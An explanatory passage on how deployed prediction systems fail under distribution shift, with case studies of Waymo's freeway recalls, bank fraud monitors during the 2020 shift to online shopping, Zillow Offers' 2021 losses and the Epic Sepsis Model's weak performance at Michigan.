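Waymo took its cars off freeways and updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It also let remote workers do more if a car entered one. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June. But between 1 October and 6 November there were eight more incidents in closed lanes, and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

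Two incidents prompted California to act. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. A widely shared video of the incident does not show what the car had detected. The software may have failed to recognise the police cars or treated them as slow vehicles to overtake.

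On 11 November California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problems. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other US markets. This was the company's second freeway pause in a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo had no permanent fix when it filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November.

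### The same error in many cars

Waymo's cars share their software, so they can make the same mistakes. Waymo issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars crashed into the same truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other, according to The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024).

Suppose that 100 human drivers pass a confusing set of cones each night, and each has an independent 1% chance of entering the closed lane. On average one driver enters it, and the chance that seven or more do on a given night is about 1 in 14,000. If 100 identical driverless cars pass instead, and their software misreads the cone layout on 1% of nights, the average is still one car a night, but on a bad night all 100 enter the lane where people are working. Real driverless cars fall between these two cases, because each approaches at a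 different moment with different traffic around it.

Robotaxis that all rely on the same remote workers can also fail together, even when their driving software is sound, as happened in the blackout. A regulator can take a whole fleet off the road too, as the DMV did when it suspended Cruise's permits after the company's collision.

Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction fixes every car. Waymo's June update reached all its driverless cars in two weeks, and the company applied the flood restrictions within a day. But Waymo can prevent repeats only if it notices the first error quickly. In Phoenix, one car drove past a ramp closure sign on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the incidents on 20 April.

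## Fraud monitors and the sudden move to online payment

A bank's fraud monitor, like a robotaxi fleet with shared software, can make the same mistake thousands of times. In spring 2020, shops closed because of Covid-19, and people bought things online that they had always bought in person. Because of this distribution shift, some monitors treated honest purchases as possible theft. The extent of the damage is unclear because banks and vendors published very few false-alarm rates.

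### How a monitor scores a payment

When someone pays online, the monitor has a fraction of a second to score the payment. It compares details such as the amount and currency with the card's recent history. *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a major French bank, with 145 such inputs per payment, including running averages of earlier payments.

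A supervised model learns from labelled payments and is good at recognising fraud that resembles earlier fraud. An anomaly detector learns only what genuine payments look like and gives a high score to anything unusual, so it may catch a new kind of theft but may also flag an honest customer who does something new.

In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) draw on their work at the travel site Booking.com to describe how a fraud detection system handles a payment. The system combines a model's score with rules written by fraud investigators, then lets the payment through, asks the customer for extra verification, blocks the payment or passes the case to an investigator. The verification may be a code sent by text message, which takes a genuine customer a few seconds. A block may prevent their purchase, and an investigation can take minutes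 to days.

### What happened in spring 2020

In the UK, the online share of retail spending rose from 9% to 19% over seven years, then to 33.4% in the four months to May 2020. Martin (2020) points out in *Shopping may never be the same again*, an article for the Office for National Statistics (ONS), that part of this jump came from a fall in total spending, which was still 14% below its pre-pandemic level in May. Allowing for that, people were spending about 50% more online than before. In the US, online sales rose from $160.4 billion to $211.5 billion in a single quarter, according to eMarketer's *US Ecommerce Sales Grew by Nearly a Third in Q2*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Data on Fast-Growing Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2020) put them at 16.1% of all retail sales.

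Accounts differ on how the monitors coped. Central Banking's *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems* reported that banks faced a sharp rise in fraud while their detection systems struggled and produced false positives (false alarms). Chartis Research's *Fraud-busting in the new 'normal'* described "dramatically more false positives" at a time when many financial firms had fewer staff to investigate them. Neither account gives a false-alarm rate. They are less independent than they look, because Central Banking and Chartis belong to the same publisher, Infopro Digital.

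*How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models* (Heaven, 2020) reports that Featurespace, a company that sells fraud monitors, had not seen its AI "hit too badly". Its founder, David Excell, spoke to MIT Technology Review for the article. People kept shopping on Amazon and paying for Netflix, but they bought fewer expensive items and shopped at fewer new places, both of which usually raise suspicion. Featurespace's engineers had to step in only for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools, which were mid-priced and unusual for many customers.

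British sales figures only partly support this. The ONS found that sales volumes at hardware, paint and glass stores rose by 67.4% in May, but this only returned them to their usual level after a steep fall. However, household goods stores made 55.6% of their sales online in April, so even a normal amount of spending on home improvement could have included many unusual payments for a fraud monitor to process.

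Excell had a commercial reason to play down any trouble. An article about Featurespace in The Paypers, a payments news site, claimed that the performance of machine-learning models does not degrade over time, which is hard to reconcile with engineers having to adjust them for power tools. But Excell gave a specific account and admitted a fault, and a monitor that closely tracks each customer's habits would plausibly cope better than one with a fixed definition of normal spending.

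### More alerts from the same model

An invented example shows how the number of alerts can double without any change in the model. A bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its monitor catches 800 of those. The monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine purchases that are familiar for the customer and 5% of those that are unfamiliar. Then the unfamiliar share of genuine purchases rises from 2% to 20%:

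| | 2% unfamiliar | 20% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar genuine payments | 979,020 | 799,200 |
| False alarms among them (0.5%) | 4,895 | 3,996 |
| Unfamiliar genuine payments | 19,980 | 199,800 |
| False alarms among them (5%) | 999 | 9,990 |
| Frauds caught | 800 | 800 |
| All alerts | 6,694 | 14,786 |
| Precision | 12.0% | 5.4% |

Sensitivity stays at 80%, so a bank that tracked only the share of fraud it caught would miss the change, though the staff who check the alerts would notice it. If they can check 7,000 alerts, they could check every one before the shift but fewer than half afterwards. If they then pick alerts at random, they find only about 380 of the 800 frauds. Starting with the highest scores would help only if the scores still put fraud near the top. Hospitals face a similar burden from alerts about patients. If the bank blocks payments automatically instead, customers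 have about 14,000 genuine payments refused, up from about 5,900 before the shift.

The starting precision of 12% is realistic. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) reports raising precision from 11.7% to 41% on card data from the Spanish bank BBVA. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) reports a precision of 86%, with false alarms on only 0.167% of genuine payments. However, its model caught just 28% of the fraud, and 3.4% of the payments in the test were fraudulent. With one fraud in every thousand payments, as in the example, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 14%.

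### What banks and researchers measured

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% reported that Covid had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models (*How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, 2021). This is better evidence than a vendor's word, but the published results do not separate fraud models from others or show how large the effect was. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew think the likely causes were economic changes such as rising unemployment and relief for mortgage borrowers (*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, 2020). Those changes would affect lending models more than fraud models.

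Thimonier and colleagues measured fraud models directly, though in a research test and not in live use. They trained LightGBM, a widely used supervised model, on three-quarters of the French bank's payments from 2018–19 in each of two countries. They then tested it on the remaining quarter and on payments from 2020–21:

| | Country A, 2018–19 | Country A, 2020–21 | Country B, 2018–19 | Country B, 2020–21 |
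|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fraud scores higher than a genuine payment | 90% | 66% | 94% | 76% |
| Share of fraud caught | 21.5% | 0.7% | 17.2% | 0.5% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the first row. For the second row, the researchers set the threshold so that the model flagged as many payments as there were frauds, which makes sensitivity and precision equal.

Covid was probably not the only cause of this large drop. Fraudsters also had time to change their methods, and the bank's data came from two separate datasets, one for each period. The researchers also did not retrain the model, whereas a bank normally would have at some point. The anomaly detectors in the same test generally declined less, but most had scored low to begin with. One of them, ECOD, stayed at about 62% on the first measure in country A.

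No bank or vendor seems to have published a live fraud monitor's false-alarm rates from both before and after March 2020. Several 2026 studies examine how to detect and handle such shifts, but not what happened to monitors in spring 2020.

### Changed customers or changed fraudsters

Fraud monitoring often relies on customers being more predictable than thieves. Visa, which now owns Featurespace, writes in *A smarter future for fraud prevention* that customers' habits tend to be "more stable than fraud itself". But in spring 2020 many customers changed their habits within weeks.

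*Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), a survey of research, distinguishes two kinds of change with the formula

P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x)

where x stands for the details of a payment and y for whether it is fraudulent. In covariate shift, people buy different things, so P(x) changes, but a payment with given details is as likely to be fraudulent as before. In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, for example because thieves adopt a new method and payments that used to be safe no longer are.

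A change in customers' behaviour can cause both. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 frauds in the example are unfamiliar purchases. Before the shift, 600 of 20,580 unfamiliar payments are fraudulent, or 2.9%. After the shift, 600 of 200,400 are fraudulent, or 0.3%. An unfamiliar payment is now only about a tenth as likely to be fraudulent, even though the thieves have not changed what they do.

If honest customers are making the extra unfamiliar payments, the monitor should treat unfamiliarity as weaker evidence of fraud, but if thieves are making them, it should become stricter. In 2020 both groups may have changed their behavior, since banks were reporting more fraud as well as more false alarms. Tax and colleagues note that fraudsters tend to change their attacks gradually, repeating what works, so a sudden shift across all customers suggests an innocent cause. This evidence is not conclusive,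 because thieves can hide among the new online shoppers.

### Why confirmed fraud arrives too late

Confirmed labels would settle the question, but they come slowly. A cardholder has to notice a theft and report it, which Tax and colleagues say takes days to weeks. Genuine payments take longer to confirm because nobody reports them. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) explains that most are labelled only after a fixed waiting period. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that periods of 120 days or more are common when payment companies evaluate fraud models. With a 120-day wait, a genuine payment made on 23 March 2020, when many British shops closed, would not have had a final label until 21 July, two months after garden centres and hardware stores began reopening.

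The missing labels also bias the bank's data, because the bank may never learn whether a payment the monitor blocked was genuine. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) warns of selection bias when the model's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. A bank can avoid this by approving a random sample of payments regardless of their score. In the example, approving 1% of payments this way would reveal the outcomes of about 148 payments that the monitor would have blocked, but would also let through about 8 frauds.

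Even a complete record of confirmed fraud is of limited use for detecting payments by organised fraud rings. In the test data of *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, 78% of these payments happened before any institution had confirmed the ring. With a seven-day delay in confirmation, the figure was 89%.

### Four responses and their risks

A drift measure can raise the alarm without labels, by comparing recent payments with those the model learned from. One that banks often use is the population stability index. For each category of payment, it multiplies the change in share by the logarithm of the ratio between the new share and the old, and then adds up the results. For the example this gives

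(0.20 − 0.02) × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.02) + (0.80 − 0.98) × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.45.

A common rule of thumb treats an index above 0.25 as a large shift. But the index would be the same if all the extra unfamiliar payments were thefts. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites research showing that, without labels, only changes in P(x), the distribution of inputs, can be detected. Some tools instead estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence scores. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that these estimates are typically too high under concept drift, because the confidence scores become unreliable.

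Changing the threshold is quicker, since the bank can raise it the same day and alerts fall at once. Suppose this halves both false-alarm rates in the example but reduces the frauds caught from 800 to 600. Alerts drop from 14,786 to 7,593, close to their old level, and missed frauds rise from 200 to 400. Precision recovers only to 7.9%, because an unfamiliar genuine purchase is still ten times as likely as a familiar one to cause a false alarm. Raising the threshold is also dangerous if thieves have become more active, and the bank may not find out for weeks.

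Retraining can correct the model itself if the new data are sound. If the bank retrains in May on April's payments, it may label thefts not yet reported as genuine payments, and so teach the model that the newest fraud is normal. Waiting for reliable labels means running the old model for months. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) combines two models, one that learns from investigators' recent findings and one that learns from delayed labels. The investigators' findings give the bank fresher information, but mostly about payments that the monitor had already flagged.

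Teams often decide when to retrain by habit. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), most retrain either every night, when a dashboard alarm goes off, or when someone notices a problem, and the old model keeps making decisions until its replacement is ready. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes retraining only when the drift is confirmed, labels are available, and the current model has become worse. These conditions are partly meant to prevent retraining on corrupted data, which can look like drift. For example, if a payment processor starts sending the wrong shop category, the bank should repair the feed instead of retraining the model.

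A retrained model can also become outdated when customers' habits change again. In May 2020 nobody knew how much of the move online would last. Some of it clearly did. Online sales made up about 18% of US retail sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026). But a bank that had trained its monitor only on lockdown payments could have had another surge in false alarms when customers went back to restaurants and travel.

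A manual rule can fix a narrow problem within hours. For the surge in power tools, an investigator could tell the system to ignore an unfamiliar shop category if the customer's address and device are familiar. This leaves the rest of the model unchanged and needs no labels, but the investigator has to know why people are suddenly buying power tools. Thieves may exploit this exception, since power tools are easy to resell. Tax and colleagues note that rules can lose their effect soon after investigators add them, so each one needs an expiry date or a reviewer.

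## Zillow's home valuations and the 2021 housing market

In 2021 the US property website Zillow lost $881 million before tax on Zillow Offers, a division that bought houses at prices based largely on software, renovated them and resold them. An average home took more than two months to resell, so Zillow learned only later whether each purchase had been a good decision. When it announced in November that it would close the division, it owned about 9,800 homes and had agreed to buy roughly 8,200 more.

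### From valuation to resale

Zillow Offers was an "iBuyer" (short for "instant buyer"), a company that uses software to make homeowners a quick cash offer. Each purchase involved five steps:

1. Zillow estimated the home's value today.
2. It forecast the price the home would fetch three to six months later.
3. It subtracted the expected costs of repairing, holding and selling the home.
4. It made an offer, which the owner could refuse.
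5. If the owner accepted, Zillow renovated the home and resold it.

The margin was thin. Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results*, part of its accounts for the third quarter of 2021, gives averages for the 3,032 homes it sold in those three months:

| | Average per home |
|---|---|
| Resale price | $386,772 |
| Purchase price | $354,482 |
| Renovation | $7,369 |
| Holding costs, such as property tax and insurance | $2,412 |
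| Selling costs, mainly agents' commissions | $13,326 |
| Interest | $2,102 |
| Left over | $7,081 |

The profit was 1.8% of the resale price, so a forecast 2% too high would have turned it into a loss. Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, told investors on an earnings call that the company had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even (Zillow, 2021). He wanted Zillow to be a "market maker", a dealer that earns a little on each trade without betting on where prices will go.

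Zillow based its offers on valuations that insiders called "Zprices", according to Bloomberg Businessweek. These were separate from the Zestimate, the free estimate of a home's current value that Zillow has published since 2006. Many people confuse the Zestimate with the prices Zillow paid, and CNET's *What happened at Zillow?* (2021) treats them as the same thing. In the early days, Zillow also hired local estate agents to price each home, compared their figure with the software's, and had property experts in Seattle check the offer.

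The Zestimate's accuracy shows how hard it is to estimate a home's current value. According to Zillow's 2021 annual report (*Form 10-K*), half of Zestimates were within 2.65% of the sale price for homes listed for sale, but only within 7.26% for other homes. On a $400,000 home, those errors are about $11,000 and $29,000. An asking price is a strong clue to a home's value, but an owner who wants an instant offer may not have set one. Zillow did not have to rely on the Zestimate alone for its offers, so the error in its purchase prices may have been smaller. But it also had to forecast the market months ahead, which the Zestimate does not do.

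### From the 2018 launch to the closure

Zillow began buying homes in 2018. It stopped in early 2020 because of the pandemic and had resumed in all its markets by early August. Zillow told shareholders at the time that it bought 808 homes and sold 583 in the third quarter of that year.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought twelve times as many homes as it had a year earlier. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it bought 9,680 homes that quarter, over three times as many as it sold. Its inventory must therefore have grown from about 3,100 homes to 9,790 in three months.

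On 18 October, Zillow announced that it would sign no more contracts to buy homes that year, and blamed a lack of capacity to renovate and process them. On 2 November, it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It still had to complete the purchases it had agreed to, so it bought roughly 8,500 more homes in the last quarter while selling 8,353. By early February 2022, it had sold or found buyers for more than 85% of the homes it expected to resell.

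The average return on each home, before interest, shows how quickly the business changed:

| Homes sold in | Number | Average return per home | Share of resale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2020 | 583 | −$2,868 | −0.9% |
| First half of 2021 | 4,051 | about $20,500 | 5.6% |
| Third quarter of 2021 | 3,032 | $9,183 | 2.4% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | 8,353 | −$24,738 | −6.2% |

Zillow missed its two-point target in both directions. Its large profits in early 2021 came from prices rising faster than it had forecast, so they too reflected forecast error.

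### Why the published losses differ

Reports of the closure give losses from about $300 million to almost $900 million. Most of these figures are correct but measure different things:

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $304 million | The third-quarter write-down, a cut in the book value of homes Zillow already owned |
| $381 million | The home-buying division's third-quarter loss before interest, depreciation, and staff pay in shares |
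| $422 million | The division's full third-quarter loss before tax, including the write-down |
| $544 to $569 million | The write-downs Zillow expected in November for the third and fourth quarters together |
| $408 million | The write-downs it actually recorded for 2021 |
| $881 million | The division's loss before tax for 2021 |
| $528 million | The whole company's net loss for 2021, after profits elsewhere |

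Michigan Public reported that Zillow lost $304 million on the programme that quarter, but in its closure announcement, Zillow (2021) gave that figure only for the write-down. The full loss also included costs such as staff and marketing.

The half-billion-dollar figure was a forecast, and it proved too high. In a letter to shareholders, Zillow (2022) reported fourth-quarter write-downs of $93 million instead of the $240 to $265 million it had forecast, because homes had sold for more than it expected. The Real Deal (2022) still reported that Zillow had written down more than half a billion dollars. Zillow's own totals also differ, by less than 3%. The letter gives $405 million for the two quarters, but the quarterly figures of $304 million and $93 million add up to $397 million. The annual report gives $407.9 million for the year.

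Accounting rules also make the third quarter look worse and the fourth look better. Zillow recorded a loss as soon as it expected an unsold home to sell for less than it had cost. In the third quarter, these losses led to a gross loss of $80,771 per home sold, even though the homes it sold had made money. In the fourth quarter, Zillow reported a gross profit of $1,714 per home because it had already cut the book value of many of the homes it sold. The return of −$24,738 compares those sales with what Zillow originally paid.

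### Why owners accept the offers that are too high

A buyer can estimate prices correctly on average and still overpay, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose, leaving aside costs and profit, that a company offers to buy 1,000 homes worth $400,000 each, and that half its offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. Owners are more likely to accept the high offers, so the company overpays on most of the homes it buys.

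| Offer | Offers made | Offers accepted | Overpayment per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| $420,000 | 500 | 80 | $20,000 |
| $380,000 | 500 | 20 | −$20,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | $12,000 on average |

The average offer is exactly $400,000, so the estimates are unbiased. But four of every five accepted offers are high ones, and the company overpays by

0.8 × $20,000 − 0.2 × $20,000 = $12,000.

On 100 homes, that is $1.2 million.

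Economists call this adverse selection. The owner may know about a damp basement or a noisy neighbour that the software missed. But it happens even if she knows of no such problem, as long as she has asked an estate agent what the house would fetch and takes the better price.

Lowering every offer by $12,000 may not solve the problem. The high offers fall to $408,000 and the low ones to $368,000, which even fewer owners will accept. If nine of every ten accepted offers are high ones, the company still overpays by an average of $4,000 per home (0.9 × $8,000 − 0.1 × $32,000), and it buys fewer homes.

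*Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022), a business-school case study, suggests adverse selection as one possible reason for the failure. Zillow left room for it, since only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted one. Human checks might have caught some of the defects that the software missed, but Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Zillow cut back these checks to make offers faster. Zillow could have measured the effect of adverse selection by comparing its valuations with the later sale prices of homes whose owners had refused its offer, but it does not seem to have published such a comparison.

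But selection cannot easily explain why the losses came when they did, because owners could also turn down low offers in early 2021, when Zillow was making 5.6% on each home. Selection probably reduced Zillow's profits throughout, and something else turned them into losses.

### When prices rise more slowly than forecast

House prices did not have to fall for Zillow to lose money. Suppose that a home is worth $400,000 today and prices have been rising by 1.5% a month. A company that expects this to continue forecasts a price of $424,500 in four months. It subtracts $27,000 for costs and $8,500 for profit, and offers $389,000. The result depends on what prices then do:

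| Actual growth per month | Resale price after four months | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $433,000 | $17,000 |
| 1.5% | $424,500 | $8,500 |
| 1% | $416,200 | $200 |
| 0.5% | $408,100 | −$7,900 |
| 0% | $400,000 | −$16,000 |

At 0.5% a month, prices are still rising more than 6% a year, but the company loses money because the prices it paid assumed faster growth. This is a distribution shift like the one in card payments in 2020, except that here the change was in the price the model had to predict.

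On Zillow's earnings call, its chief financial officer, Allen Parker, said the company's forecasts had not kept up with rapidly rising prices in the first half of 2021. Prices kept rising in the second half, but much more slowly. The number of sales was an earlier sign of the slowdown. According to Bank of America figures reported in *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021), sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 were 48% above the previous year's level in May 2021, but only about 3% above it by the autumn.

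The bank also examined more than 300 homes that Zillow had for sale. Zillow had first listed them at about 5% more than it paid, then cut the asking prices by about 6%. In Austin, Texas, its asking prices were on average 7% below its purchase prices. Those purchase prices were equivalent to growth of 27% a year since each home's previous sale, compared with 6% a year over five years for homes across the city. This comparison probably exaggerates how much Zillow overpaid, because the average for a home last sold in 2020 covers only boom months, and earlier owners may have renovated some of the homes.

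### Errors that thousands of homes share

Zillow might have expected its mistakes to cancel out over thousands of homes. That works for errors that are independent, such as missing a leaking roof in one house and a new kitchen in another. If e is the typical size of such an error, s the typical size of an error that affects every home alike, and n the number of homes, then the typical error in the average is

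√(s² + e² ÷ n).

If a company buys 10,000 homes with independent valuation errors of typically $20,000 each, those errors average out to about $200 per home. But if it also overestimates the whole market by 3%, or $12,000 on a $400,000 home, that error stays at $12,000 per home however many it buys, and the total loss is about $120 million. Buying in many cities helps only if their markets move separately. In September 2021, just over half of Zillow's housing inventory by value was in California, Florida and Texas, and a rise in mortgage rates affects all three.

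The number of homes a company buys also depends on the error in its price forecasts. Suppose its forecasts are $20,000 too low in one quarter, so few owners accept its offers and it buys 2,000 homes. In the next quarter they are $20,000 too high, and it buys 10,000. The two errors average zero, but the company gains $40 million on the first group and loses $200 million on the second. This is adverse selection across time, and Zillow's purchases fit the pattern. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in the first half of 2021, Zillow's forecasts were too low, so its offers were weak and it bought fewer homes than it wanted. In the third quarter it bought more than twice as many homes as in the second, at prices that soon proved too high.

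### The case against management

Barton, the chief executive, blamed the market in the closure announcement, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". He cited the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and an unprecedented price rise, and told investors that Zillow had been wrong in both directions. Some outsiders agreed, including Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing data company Zonda, who said that "COVID broke our models" (Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*).

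Bloomberg Businessweek's account, based on current and former employees, competitors and business partners, puts more of the blame on how Zillow used its software. Zillow was losing purchases because its forecasts were low, so in the second quarter it "turned up the dials" and raised its offers. Only one person, who is unnamed, described that decision. But Parker came close to confirming the motive on the earnings call, when he said that Zillow had chosen to grow after a good first quarter although its forecasts were lagging behind prices. The annual report describes the overpayment as unintentional, which is compatible with both accounts because Zillow could have meant to raise its offers without meaning to pay too much.

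Raising Zillow's offers was defensible at the time, since doing so corrects a known error if forecasts have been too low for months. But the correction is based on past sales, and the market may have changed by the time the homes are resold. An increase that suited the spring of 2021 was too large by the autumn.

Zillow also had a strong reason to keep buying, because it needed far more sales to cover overheads such as staff and marketing. In the first half of 2021, the homes it sold returned about $83 million before interest, but the division lost $118 million because of those overheads. Fortune (2022) quotes Jeremy Wacksman, a senior Zillow executive, on the need to automate transactions efficiently enough to cover the fixed cost. Barton wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month by 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zillow’s flipping halt marks major collapse in housing push*. At about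 $333,000 a home, that would have brought in $20 billion a year, the revenue goal Zillow set when it entered the business.

The teaching case *When Strength Turns Into Weakness* (Gudigantala and Mehrotra, 2024) argues that this focus on growth over profit upset the balance between the prices the software predicted and the prices Zillow paid. The focus resembled the hospitals' use of cost as a proxy for illness, since the number of homes bought was easy to measure but a poor indicator of whether the purchases were sound.

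Zillow gave renovation delays as the reason for its October pause. The delays were real, but they cost much less than Zillow was losing on the homes it sold. Bloomberg Businessweek found that the median time Zillow held a home rose from about 50 days for homes sold in March to 84 in October. In the third quarter, holding costs and interest came to $4,514 per home over an average of 74 days, or $61 a day. At that rate, an extra 34 days would cost about $2,100, less than a tenth of the average loss on homes sold in the fourth quarter.

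Delays can also do indirect damage by extending the period a forecast has to cover. Zillow's lenders limited how many homes it could own for more than six months, so some of its price cuts may have come from the need to sell quickly. Analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets found two-thirds of the Zillow listings they examined priced below what the company had paid, by 4.5% on average. But Zillow partly caused the backlog by choosing to buy so many homes.

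The evidence suggests that forecast errors made the homes unprofitable, and that the decisions to raise offers and buy faster made those errors much more expensive. Zillow has not published what the software recommended before managers raised the prices, so it is unclear how much the company would have lost with the same forecasts and more cautious offers.

### Opendoor and Redfin in the same market

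Competitors faced the same housing market, which makes them a useful test of Barton's explanation. Redfin, a property company with a home-buying business of its own, began making more conservative offers in March 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, kept growing. RISMedia reported its third-quarter results:

| Third quarter of 2021 | Zillow Offers | Opendoor |
|---|---|---|
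| Homes bought | 9,680 | 15,181 |
| Homes sold | 3,032 | just under 6,000 |
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Homes bought for each one sold | 3.2 | about 2.5 |

Opendoor bought over 50% more homes than Zillow in the quarter that led Zillow to close its home-buying business, yet Opendoor kept operating. If unpredictable prices alone had been enough to cause Zillow's failure, Opendoor should have been in at least as much trouble. Redfin's caution also suggests that the risk was visible by spring.

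Comparing Zillow with its competitors has limits, because neither Opendoor nor a smaller rival, Offerpad, was profitable. CNET concluded that competitors had worked out how to make iBuying succeed, partly because both companies had record revenue, but revenue rises when a company sells more homes, even if it loses money on them. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* found that the median markup on homes that iBuyers bought and sold fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter. Opendoor made more than half of all iBuyer purchases that quarter, so its own markups had probably fallen too.

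Opendoor, founded in 2014, had four more years of experience than Zillow in buying homes. It may have bought different kinds of homes in different neighbourhoods, and it sold more of its homes before the slowdown. Buying and selling homes was Opendoor's main business, so it could not easily stop. Zillow's advertising and technology division made a profit of $130 million in the third quarter alone, so Zillow had a reason to stop buying homes and another business to rely on.

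Opendoor reported a net loss of more than $900 million in the third quarter of 2022, after mortgage rates had risen sharply and prices had begun to fall in many cities. Much of the loss came from writing down the value of its homes. Opendoor's success in 2021 therefore did not mean that it could forecast a turning market. That success still weakens Barton's explanation of why Zillow failed when it did, but the later loss supports his broader worry about the risk of owning thousands of homes.

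Barton told employees that Zillow Offers would need to be at least ten times larger to succeed. In the fourth quarter of 2021, Zillow lost about $207 million, before interest, on the homes it sold. At ten times the size, the same percentage loss would have been about $2.1 billion in three months, nearly four times what Zillow's advertising and technology division earned in the whole year.

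## Sepsis alerts that performed worse in other hospitals

Hospitals often buy prediction models that suppliers trained on other hospitals' patients. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of one such model, the Epic Sepsis Model, on patients at their own hospital. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts on 18% of all patients.

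Researchers call such a test external validation because the patients come from a place that supplied none of the training data. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 56% of the country's hospitals and health systems kept their patient records in software from the model's maker, Epic Systems.

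### From patient record to alert

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Antibiotics and fluids work best when given early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in deaths. But early sepsis is easy to miss because signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat also occur in other conditions (NHLBI, *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*).

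The model's first version uses a patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. Every 15 to 20 minutes, it multiplies each item by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh explains that the score represents the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6, so a patient with only a 6% chance of sepsis could set off an alert.

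An alert asks a nurse or doctor to reassess the patient. If sepsis looks likely, they may take blood cultures, measure lactate (a substance that builds up when organs lack oxygen) and start fluids and antibiotics. The alert helps only if it comes before staff have reached the same conclusion themselves. Take an invented patient:

- **10:00:** the score is 3.
- **10:30:** a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics.
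- **10:45:** the score, which takes medicines into account, rises to 9 and triggers an alert.
- **11:30:** the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

The doctor learned nothing from the alert. Researchers would still find that the model predicted sepsis 45 minutes ahead if they counted every score before 11:30, but that it missed the case if they counted only scores before 10:30.

### The test at Michigan

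The Michigan researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They left out stays on wards where the alerts were already live, since the alerts could have changed the patients' care. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a relevant diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ damage within six hours. The published counts at a threshold of 6 give this table:

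| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 33% of the stays that involved sepsis (its sensitivity). Only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis (its precision), compared with 7% of all stays. In an editorial, Habib (2021) suggests adding sensitivity to specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly does not flag. A coin flip scores 1 and a perfect model scores 2. Habib advises caution below 1.5, and the Michigan figures add up to 1.16.

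These results all depend on the threshold, whereas the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across every possible threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

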